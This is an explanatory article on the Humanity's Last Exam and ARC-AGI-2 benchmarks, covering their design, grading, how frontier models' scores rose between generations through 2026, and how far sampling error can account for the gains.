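# Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2: what jumps in benchmark scores between AI model generations do and do not establish

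## What are Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and ARC-AGI-2 are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. HLE consists of 2,500 academic questions, most of them at graduate level or above, on subjects from category theory to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, and released it in early 2025. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles on coloured grids, each with a hidden rule that the solver must work out from a few examples. It is the second version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, where artificial general intelligence (AGI) means machine intelligence as broad as a human's. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs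 competitions for AI researchers, released it in March 2025.

Most of the systems tested are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers replace their models every few months, and each replacement counts as a new generation. At first, the best models scored in single digits on both tests. By 2026 the top scores were well above 50% on HLE and above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and much of the rise came in large jumps between generations. What such a jump means depends on what the tests contain and how the scores are produced.

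### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE was built because LLMs had come to answer more than 90% of the questions on Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a popular academic exam for AI. That exam was saturated, meaning that top scores were so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separated one system from another. To make a harder exam, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium asked experts for difficult questions and kept the ones that the models of the day got wrong, as they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

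Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. They wanted original questions with one short answer that experts would accept and that a quick web search would not find. They refused open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything about weapons of mass destruction. Contributors had to submit each question with its answer, a detailed solution, and their name and affiliation.

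Before any reviewer saw a question, the organisers tested it on several leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by altering the number of choices. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

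Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then assessed the questions. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, with a score against a rubric and advice to the contributor on making it more precise. That narrowed the pool to 6,000 candidates. In the second round, the organisers and reviewers approved questions that had done well in the first. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, includes the instructions to reviewers. A review took three to five minutes on average, and reviewers could pass a question without checking its answer if the check would take longer than five minutes, so the answer key could contain errors.

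The organisers kept removing questions after the launch. They invited the public to report mistakes and checked the reports, consulting the questions' authors when necessary. They also looked for questions that a model got right with a search tool and wrong without one, reviewed these by hand, and removed any that were easy to answer with a web search. The public set now has 2,500 questions, or one for every 28 logged attempts.

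The organisers also hold back a private set of questions. Anyone can download the public ones, so a developer may train a model on them, on purpose or by accident. This is a form of contamination, which occurs when test questions, their answers or close relatives of either reach a model before or during the test. If a model did much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones, the organisers would have reason to suspect contamination.

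Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, humanities and social science 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4%, and other subjects 9%. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the others require an exact short answer. Around 14% include an image. Models that cannot process images are tested only on the text-only questions, and their scores are not directly comparable with scores on the full set.

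One of the organisers' published samples, a computer-science question from a contributor at Queen Mary University of London, gives an idea of the level. Take a graph, meaning a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs. Pick an edge and label its two ends 0 and 1. At each step, choose one of the two ends by a coin flip and move it to a random neighbour of the other end, which stays put. For which of five classes of graph does this process always settle into one long-run distribution, with every labelled edge equally likely? The options are:

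- A: non-bipartite regular graphs
- B: connected cubic graphs
- C: connected graphs
- D: connected non-bipartite graphs
- E: connected bipartite graphs

The equal distribution, once reached, persists on any graph, because each step redraws one end evenly from all the positions open to it. The answer therefore depends on whether the process can get from any labelled edge to any other. It can't if the graph is disconnected, or if it is bipartite, meaning that its points fall into two groups with edges only between the groups. In a bipartite graph, the moving end always lands next to the end that stayed, so it never leaves its original group. On a connected graph that isn't bipartite, which is one with a cycle of odd length, the two ends can swap and the process can reach every labelled edge. The answer is D, because each of the other options allows some graph that is disconnected or bipartite.

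Someone who has taken a course on random processes could solve this question in a few minutes. Other HLE questions require knowledge that very few people have, such as how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

Grading is automatic. A standard prompt asks the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then receives the question, the response and the official answer, with instructions to judge only whether the two answers match and not to attempt the problem itself. That can still take some mathematics. In one example that the organisers print, the official answer was

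$$\frac{\cos(\pi/n)}{2\,(1+\cos(\pi/n))}$$

and the model under test had written

$$\frac{\cot(\pi/n)}{2\cot(\pi/2n)}.$$

The judge used the half-angle identity $\tan(\pi/2n)=\sin(\pi/n)/(1+\cos(\pi/n))$ to establish that these are equal, and marked the response correct.

A model's score on Humanity's Last Exam is the percentage of questions it gets right. Grading compares only the final answer with the official one, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning counts in full, and a correct answer counts as a mistake if the official answer is wrong. The organisers also report a calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, half of the answers it gives with 50% confidence are correct.

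### ARC-AGI-2

The grid puzzles come from a theory of intelligence that François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, set out in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (as quoted in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*), taking into account priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are the knowledge about the kind of task that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it gets along the way. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how much the new tasks differ from anything it has encountered. On this view, a system is more intelligent if it needs less prior knowledge and less practice to acquire a skill.

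Skill alone is therefore poor evidence of intelligence. ARC Prize says that a developer with unlimited priors or training data can "buy" skill at a task. A child who learns to play Go passably in an afternoon could be a more efficient learner than a program that can beat every living player after millions of practice games.

To compare people and machines on efficiency, a test has to hold their prior knowledge constant. A history exam can't do that, and neither can anything written in English, because language is learned. Chollet therefore restricted the puzzles to what the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge: that objects persist, that agents have goals, how to count small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry or whether shapes connect. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) note in *ARC Prize 2025* that children typically acquire these ideas before the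 age of four. The solver also gets little experience with each puzzle, only a handful of examples.

HLE is nearly the opposite kind of test to ARC-AGI-2. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which draws on accumulated knowledge, from fluid intelligence, the capacity to handle a new problem. HLE relies heavily on crystallised intelligence, though its mathematics questions also need reasoning, while the ARC puzzles are meant to isolate fluid intelligence.

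An ARC-AGI-2 task begins with demonstration pairs, typically three. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that the same hidden rule produces from it. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and use up to ten colours. The solver then gets one or more test inputs and must construct their outputs, including the height and width, with every cell correct. ARC Prize allows both people and machines two attempts per test input, and a task counts as solved only if the solver gets every test input right. Blind guessing is hopeless because even a solver who knows that the output is 10×10 has $10^{100}$ ways to fill it in.

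The first illustration in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) is a puzzle whose grid contains coloured rectangles with holes and other shapes with holes. Each shape takes the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes. If a blue rectangle has one hole and a red one has two, every one-holed shape becomes blue and every two-holed shape becomes red. The rule is easy to apply once explained. The hard part is realising that the rectangles are a legend, like the key on a map, and that the number of holes, rather than size or position, links a shape to its entry. The solver has to work out this code from the puzzle itself, because the author made it up for this puzzle.

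ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 version, had the same format but simpler rules. Most of its tasks involved a single transformation, such as "objects fall down", which made it vulnerable to brute force. In a 2020 competition, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. They mainly used program search, in which software tries combinations of ready-made grid operations until one reproduces the demonstrations. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the tasks might be solvable with computing power and little abstract reasoning.

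ARC-AGI-2 answers this with compositional rules, which combine simple ideas in ways the solver has not met. Some arithmetic shows why that hurts a search program. With a library of 100 operations there are 100 one-step programs to try, and ten billion five-step ones. (A clever search prunes most of these, but the growth is still exponential.) The holes puzzle is a case of what the designers call in-context symbol definition, and they describe three more kinds of composition:

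- *Several rules at once.* In one puzzle the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each of them into the hole of the same shape.
- *Several steps in sequence.* The solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the last one went, so there is no way to jump to the end.
- *Rules that depend on context.* The solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, but a cue such as the colour of their outlines decides which side.

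The designers also made the grids larger and fuller and, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, removed every evaluation task that entrants had solved in 2020. To make sure humans could solve the puzzles, they kept a task for evaluation only if at least two ordinary people had solved it within two attempts.

The tasks fall into four sets, which differ mainly in who gets to see them.

| Set | Tasks | Who sees the tasks | Main use |
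|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Everyone | Learning the format and the core knowledge |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | Unpublished, but companies' models receive them through their interfaces | Scores of commercial models; running competition leaderboard |
| Private evaluation | 120 | Nobody outside the organisers' control | Final competition ranking |

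ARC Prize's documents differ on these numbers. Chollet and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition lists 400 training tasks and leaves out the public evaluation set. But ARC Prize names its code repository, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, as the source of truth, and that repository holds 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks. *ARC-AGI-2*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the same breakdown and a total of 1,360 tasks.

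The semi-private set exists because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models on their own servers. Testing such a model means sending it the puzzles, and after that nobody outside the company can be certain where they end up. The private set avoids this risk but excludes those models. Competition entries run offline on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, with four modest graphics processors and twelve hours for 240 tasks, or three minutes per task. The $700,000 grand prize goes to the first team to reach 85% on the private set under these conditions. A headline score for a commercial model is therefore normally a semi-private score and does not count towards the prize.

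The three evaluation sets are meant to be equally hard. ARC Prize divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. It expects an AI system's scores to differ by less than one point, unless the system has overfitted to the public tasks.

In practice, a benchmark tests a model inside a harness, which is the software around the model: the prompts, any tools such as web search or a calculator, the memory, the retries, and the method of choosing among several answers. The same model can score differently in two harnesses. It also matters who ran the test. ARC Prize measures models itself and publishes the results as verified scores, whereas anyone can run a model on the public HLE questions and announce a score. ARC Prize also reports the cost per task, the money spent on computation for one puzzle, beside each ARC-AGI-2 score, because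 it treats intelligence as efficiency, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

### What the designers said a high score would mean

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which organised HLE, wrote early on that a model with a high score would have shown that it knows current science and can match experts on questions with one checkable answer. But they added that such a score "would not alone suggest" an ability to do research autonomously, or AGI. Their reason is that every HLE question has an answer that somebody has already found and written down, while open-ended research starts without one. In the preprint, Phan and colleagues considered it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and they called HLE "far from the last benchmark for AI".

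Taken together, several ARC Prize statements imply that solving such puzzles is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. *ARC-AGI Series* calls acquiring skills, forming abstractions and reasoning generally "pre-requisites" of an intelligence that could speed up innovation, and a machine that fails at puzzles people manage without training presumably lacks at least one of these. That solving them is not sufficient follows from defining AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, since grid puzzles sample only a small part of what humans learn.

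ARC Prize also said in advance that solving the puzzles by brute-force search, which could eventually work given unlimited time and resources, "would not represent true intelligence". It predicted that "log-linear scaling", in which each further gain of a few points takes several times as much computation as the last, would not be enough to beat ARC-AGI-2. It expected that beating the test would require new methods of adapting to a task at test time or new kinds of AI system. If that is right, a high score at a reasonable price would be evidence of a real change in how the systems work.

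Not all of ARC Prize's language is so careful. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) calls generalisation to novel tasks "the essence of intelligence", and the website calls ARC-AGI the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. Someone who read only those lines could understandably take a score of 90% as a sign that AGI was close. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduced the next test in the series after models had made great progress on ARC-AGI-2, describes the purpose of the whole series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI. That gap is a moving target, so a new test is needed whenever AI advances. This fits the definition well enough, but it also means that no score on any one version could show that the gap had closed, only that the old puzzles do not measure what remains of it. The HLE organisers'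 disclaimer is easier to check, because other people can test whether AI is capable of autonomous research.

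## How far and how fast have scores risen?

The best models available when HLE came out answered about 8% of its questions correctly, and in May 2025 OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By late 2026 the leading scores were above 60% on HLE and above 95% on ARC-AGI-2. HLE scores rose in many moderate steps, whereas half of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 came between December 2025 and February 2026. A different current model leads on each test.

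### Humanity's Last Exam

The longest consistent series of scores comes from HLE's organisers, who run each model on the full public set without tools. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports their scores up to GPT-5, and Phan and colleagues' live leaderboard has the later ones. All scores in the table are for models without tools. Those for summer 2026 come from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company that uses only HLE's text questions.

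| Released | Model | Score | Question set | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2.7% | Full | Organisers |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | Full | Organisers |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 21.6% | Full | Organisers |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 25.3% | Full | Organisers |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 38.3% | Full | Organisers |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 34.4% | Full | Organisers |
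| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 45.9% | Full | Organisers |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | Full | Organisers |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | Full | Organisers |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 55.5% | Text-only | Third party |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 54.9% | Text-only | Third party |

In September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 reached 61.4% on the text-only subset.

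No new high in this record beat the previous one by more than 14 points. The largest gain between successive generations from one developer was Google's, which rose almost 17 points in about five months from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI gained slightly more between o1 and GPT-5, but o3 came out in between. Anthropic's progress was uneven. According to Phan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 11.5% in August 2025, less than half of GPT-5's score. Opus 4.6 had tripled Opus 4.1's score by February 2026, and then Opus 4.7 added less than two points.

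The organisers' rows are close to like for like. They did change the question set once, in April 2025, when they cut about 2,700 public questions to 2,500 and replaced some of the removed ones from a reserve. Phan and colleagues found that models scored about the same on the new version, so the change can't explain any of the later gains. The text-only rows are another matter. The step from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Claude Fable 5 looks like ten points, but it crosses from one question set to another and from one tester to another, and nobody should read it as a measured gain. (The same trap exists inside the organisers' own results, where DeepSeek-R1's 8.5%, on the text questions alone, appears to beat o1's 8.0%.)

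A fairer measure of what Fable 5 added is its lead over Anthropic's previous top model, Opus 4.8, when the same tester ran both. That lead was a little over seven points in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. But Fable 5 has safety filters for topics including biology and chemistry, and when one is triggered, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Artificial Analysis saw this happen in about 8% of cases across its tests. The share may well have been higher on HLE, where biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of the questions. Because Fable 5's score includes answers from the weaker Opus 4.8, it probably understates what Fable 5 could do alone.

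Published scores for the same model also change over time. Artificial Analysis had Fable 5 at 53.3% in June and 55.5% in August. It put Opus 5 at 53% in July, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and at 54.9% a month later. The organisers' leaderboard listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 45.9% in February, and by May Phan and colleagues listed it at 46.4%. A gap of a point or two between scores published at different times is therefore not worth interpreting.

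The choice of tester matters far more. Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.7 was 46.9%, according to There's An AI For That, a directory that collects developers' claims. That is almost 11 points above the organisers' measurement, a gap six times the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Google's figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 44.4%, slightly below the organisers' result, so differences in settings, such as how long the model may reason, are a likelier explanation than developers inflating their scores. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was ahead by two or three points on the developers' figures, but Google was ahead by ten on the organisers'.

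Scores with tools should be recorded separately from scores without them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's September 2026 flagship, lists scores with tools of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's figure isn't directly comparable with the 61.4% of Opus 5.5, which didn't have tools. The launch page also calls for some caution. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* relays Fortune's finding that five of the page's figures changed after publication, including Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics test, which fell by nearly ten points. Neither HLE figure is among the changes the article describes.

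Tools can also change how models rank. Wizwand's *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only* lists results from March 2026 in which every model worked in the same kind of agent loop, alternating between reasoning and actions such as searches. Claude Opus 4.6 got 53.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.4%, although Gemini had led by more than 11 points on the organisers' test without tools. Many collections of scores leave out whether models used tools. Meta's Muse Spark has a score of 40.6% on the organisers' leaderboard, 42.8% in Meta's own figures, and 58.4% on LLM Stats, another site that gathers published results. The spread between these scores is larger than any single step in the table.

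Since September 2026, HLE's record has continued on HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 HLE questions that the organisers launched on 22 September. In an early ranking on Scale Labs, Scale AI's leaderboard site, the top score was 60.6% and Google's new Gemini 4 Argon was third at 53.2%, with margins of about three points either way. The next models scored much higher, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra at 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon at 71.3%. If the testing conditions stayed the same, the top score rose by almost 20 points in about two months, which would be the largest step in HLE's history. These figures can't be added to the table above because the 1,000 questions may be easier or harder than the full 2,500.

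Calibration improved too, but much of the improvement follows from higher accuracy. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of about 90 points if 5% of its answers are right, and about 50 if 45% are, with no change in how it estimates its confidence. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by 25 points and calibration error fell by 21, from 72 to 51. The newer model may be just as confident as the old one and right more often. OpenAI's models seem to have made more real progress in calibration. GPT-5 had an error of 50 when only a quarter of its answers were right, and GPT-5.4 Pro had an error of 38.

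### ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI-2 record is easier to assemble because ARC Prize tests most of the important models itself. The scores from June 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and those for December 2025 come from ARC Prize (2025), its review of that year's competition. Except for the Deep Think score, those for February to April 2026 come from AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. The table excludes systems that other people build around a model, such as Poetiq's, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%.

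| Date | Model | Score | Question set | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 3.0% | Semi-private | Organisers |
| December 2025 | NVARC (competition winner) | 24.0% | Private | Organisers |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31% | Semi-private | Organisers |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | Semi-private | Organisers |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 69.2% | Semi-private | Organisers |
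| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 84.6% | Semi-private | Organisers |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 77.1% | Semi-private | Organisers |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 73.3% | Semi-private | Organisers |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 75.8% | Semi-private | Organisers |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.2% | Semi-private | Organisers |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92.5% | Semi-private | Organisers |
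| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% | Semi-private | Organisers |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.0% | Semi-private | Organisers |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 93.3% | Semi-private | Organisers |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 91.3% | Semi-private | Organisers |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.8% | Semi-private | Organisers |
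| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 94.2% | Semi-private | Organisers |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 95.8% | Semi-private | Organisers |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, would fall between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 with 85.0%, but LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2* lists that score as reported by OpenAI itself.

Most of the rise in the best commercial score came in about seven months, between December 2025 and the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The score rose by 55 points in that period, compared with 35 in the seven months before it and only three in the four months after. Google made the sharpest jump by a leading model, from 31% with Gemini 3 Pro to 77.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro about three months later. Anthropic gained almost 32 points between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Both companies changed only the decimal in the model's version number, so version numbers are a poor guide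 to which releases will produce a jump.

Smaller and cheaper models made similar gains later in the year. Google's fast, inexpensive Flash line rose from 60.4% with Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July to 84.6% with Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, a gain of 24 points in just over three weeks. Inkling Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, scored 40.1% in July, and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% in November. But a new generation doesn't always score higher. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 67.1% in August, and its successor, Grok 4.7, scored 61.4% in September.

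One organisation measured these models on one set of tasks, so neighbouring rows are more comparable than in the HLE table. They differ mainly in how much reasoning each model did. Deep Think is a version of Gemini that reasons for much longer. On one ARC task that ARC Prize examined, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and Deep Think used 138,000. The longer reasoning is a likely reason Deep Think outscored the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the two rows shouldn't count as a decline. Reasoning effort also affects a single model's score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives scores of 90.4% at maximum effort and 88.3% at high effort, two levels down. That gap is wider than the one between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

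The row for the competition winner, NVARC, is the least comparable with the others. NVARC scored 24% on the private set, under the competition's tight hardware limits, at $0.20 per task. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per task and, like the other commercial models, has no score on the private set. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (June 2026), an article about Anthropic's usage policies, reports that ARC Prize at first declined to test Fable 5, but ARC Prize's results page now includes a score for the model.

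### Which model is ahead?

In September 2026, which model scored higher depended on the test. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 95.0% to 90.0% on ARC-AGI-2, but lost to it by 57.2% to 65.0% on HLE with tools. OpenAI published the HLE comparison itself, and had little reason to invent a result that favored a rival. The November models split in the same way. GPT-6.2 led Fable 5.2 by two points on ARC-AGI-2, while Fable 5.2 led by eight on HLE-Diamond. Because the ARC-AGI-2 scores were so high, the two-point gap means that Fable 5.2 failed about one and a half times as many puzzles as GPT-6.2.

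Model rankings on the two tests have differed since at least the start of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than twice the share of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that Gemini 3 Pro did, but scored lower on HLE. The size of the improvement between releases also differs by test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 but less than eight points higher on HLE. The tests' organisers measured both gains, which would be hard to reconcile if a jump on either test directly measured how much more capable a model had become in general.

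The gap between ARC-AGI-2 and HLE-Diamond scores is widest outside the leading group. In October 2026 an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as Google's best general model in February, but only 25.3% on HLE-Diamond. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 28.7% on the same tests. One plausible reason is that a small model may learn to solve grid puzzles but lack the capacity to store the specialized facts that HLE tests. Artificial Analysis found that larger downloadable models tend to score higher on its own test of factual knowledge, The Decoder reports.

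## Could a jump be due to chance or to how the questions were chosen?

Any score on a limited number of questions depends partly on luck. Luck can shift a score by about two points either way on HLE, which has 2,500 questions, and by more than six on ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 tasks. A later model could also score higher on HLE without being any better, because the organisers kept questions that certain models had got wrong. The biggest recorded jumps are too big for either effect to explain, but several of the smaller ones aren't.

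### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test as an experiment. Its questions are a sample from an endless supply of similar ones, and the aim is to estimate how a model would do on the whole supply. Suppose the model would get a share $p$ of them right. Each question then scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

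$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent questions add up, so the total over $n$ questions has a variance of $np(1-p)$. The score is that total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, a score lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For GPT-5's 25.3% on HLE, that gives a margin of 1.7 points, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports the same figure. For a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the margin is 6.4 points.

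The formula covers both luck in which questions are on the test and luck in whether the model answers them correctly on a given run. LLMs choose their words partly at random, and according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for analysing test results, two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging repeated runs reduces the second kind of luck but not the first. In Miller's example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

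HLE's organisers turn off the randomness in a model's answers where the model has that setting. This makes the answers more repeatable but doesn't make the score more precise. If a model would get one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, it now always gets the first right and the second wrong. Miller explains that this can move the variance from the answers to the questions rather than reduce it.

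The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The effect should be much smaller for HLE because its contributors supplied two or three questions each on average, though one person's questions may well resemble each other.

Chollet and colleagues report that 32% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks they tried out on people had two or more test grids. The grids in a task share a rule, so a solver who finds the rule will usually get them all, and counting each grid as a separate question would exaggerate the precision of the score. The extra grids add no precision if a task counts only when every grid is right. With partial credit, they could shrink the margin of error at a score of 85% from 6.4 points to about 5.8 at best, assuming the same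 mix of tasks. The published scores do seem to involve some averaging, because 84.6% of 120 tasks is 101.5 tasks. The half task could come from partial credit or from more than one run.

Reported margins may be too narrow for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical LLM testing pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of HLE, GPT-5's margin would be between 2.8 and 4.3 points instead of 1.7.

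### Comparing two models

When the scores of two models come from separate samples of questions, the variances add again:

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$$

Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, a difference of 7.9 points. Their standard errors are 3.3 and 2.4 points, which combine to 4.1, so the difference has a 95% margin of error of 8.0 points. On this calculation, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

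But the two models faced the same 120 tasks, and the calculation ignores this. A hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so part of the luck cancels in the difference. A paired comparison takes advantage of that by going task by task. Tasks that both models solved, or that both failed, don't favour either model. Let $b$ be the number that only the newer model solved and $c$ the number that only the older one solved. The difference in scores is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

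$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

A lead of 7.9 points is a net gain of 9.5 tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol solved everything that Deep Think solved, $c$ is zero and the margin is 4.8 points. If Deep Think solved two tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, the margin is 5.8. It rises back to 8.0 only if the models' successes were unrelated, which would mean Deep Think solved seven or eight tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Strong models tend to fail the same tasks, so the lead is probably real. Confirming this would require both models' results for each task, which a headline score doesn't provide.

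A Stanford collection records right and wrong answers from 19 models on 1,792 questions from HLE (Phan et al.), though 61% of the entries are missing. Data like these allow paired analysis, which compares two models' answers to the same questions and can be considerably more precise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Wang (2025), who showed that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis.

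Even with pairing, a very small lead could be due to chance. If two models are equally good, each task that only one of them solves is like a coin flip. Five flips will all go the same way one time in 16, and six will do so one time in 32. So if each model has a single run and gets no partial credit, a lead of fewer than six tasks, or five points, can't meet the usual 5% standard on ARC-AGI-2. Chance could therefore explain GPT-6 Astra's 2.5-point improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6.2's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2. It could also explain some apparent declines. Grok 4.7 scored almost six points below Grok 4.6, but the unpaired margin of error for that difference is 12 points.

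Record scores deserve some extra suspicion because a record is the best of many results. If five models would each average 90% in the long run, and each took a separate set of 120 tasks, the best score would on average be about 93%. Shared tasks reduce this effect because an unusually easy or hard set then shifts all five scores in the same direction. When several models are close together at the top, the highest score is probably still a little high by chance.

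Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. On his illustrative assumptions, a test needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. With the same assumptions and 80% chance, the smallest detectable difference is about 1.9 points for HLE's 2,500 questions and about 8.5 points for ARC-AGI-2's 120 tasks.

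Phan and colleagues' HLE leaderboard allows for chance by counting one model as better than another only if their 95% ranges don't overlap. This rule is stricter than the test above. Near 45%, two models must differ by about 3.9 points to get different ranks, whereas a difference of 2.8 would be enough in an unpaired test. The five models scoring between 44.3% and 46.5% therefore share second place, behind one with 54.8%.

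### Scores near zero

Both teams warn against reading much into very low scores. Chollet and colleagues say that ARC-AGI-2 scores under 5% generally aren't meaningful, because they probably come from crude shortcuts or patterns that happen to fit. In their experience, a consistent signal appears only above that level. In their May 2025 results, for example, Icecuber, the program that won the 2020 competition, scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and OpenAI's o1-pro scored 0.9%, although o1-pro had done better on ARC-AGI-1, with 23.3% to Icecuber's 17.0%. Their ARC-AGI-2 scores correspond to about two tasks and one task out of 120.

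A score of zero doesn't prove much either, because a model that solves 2.5% of such tasks on average would still fail all 120 about one time in 20.

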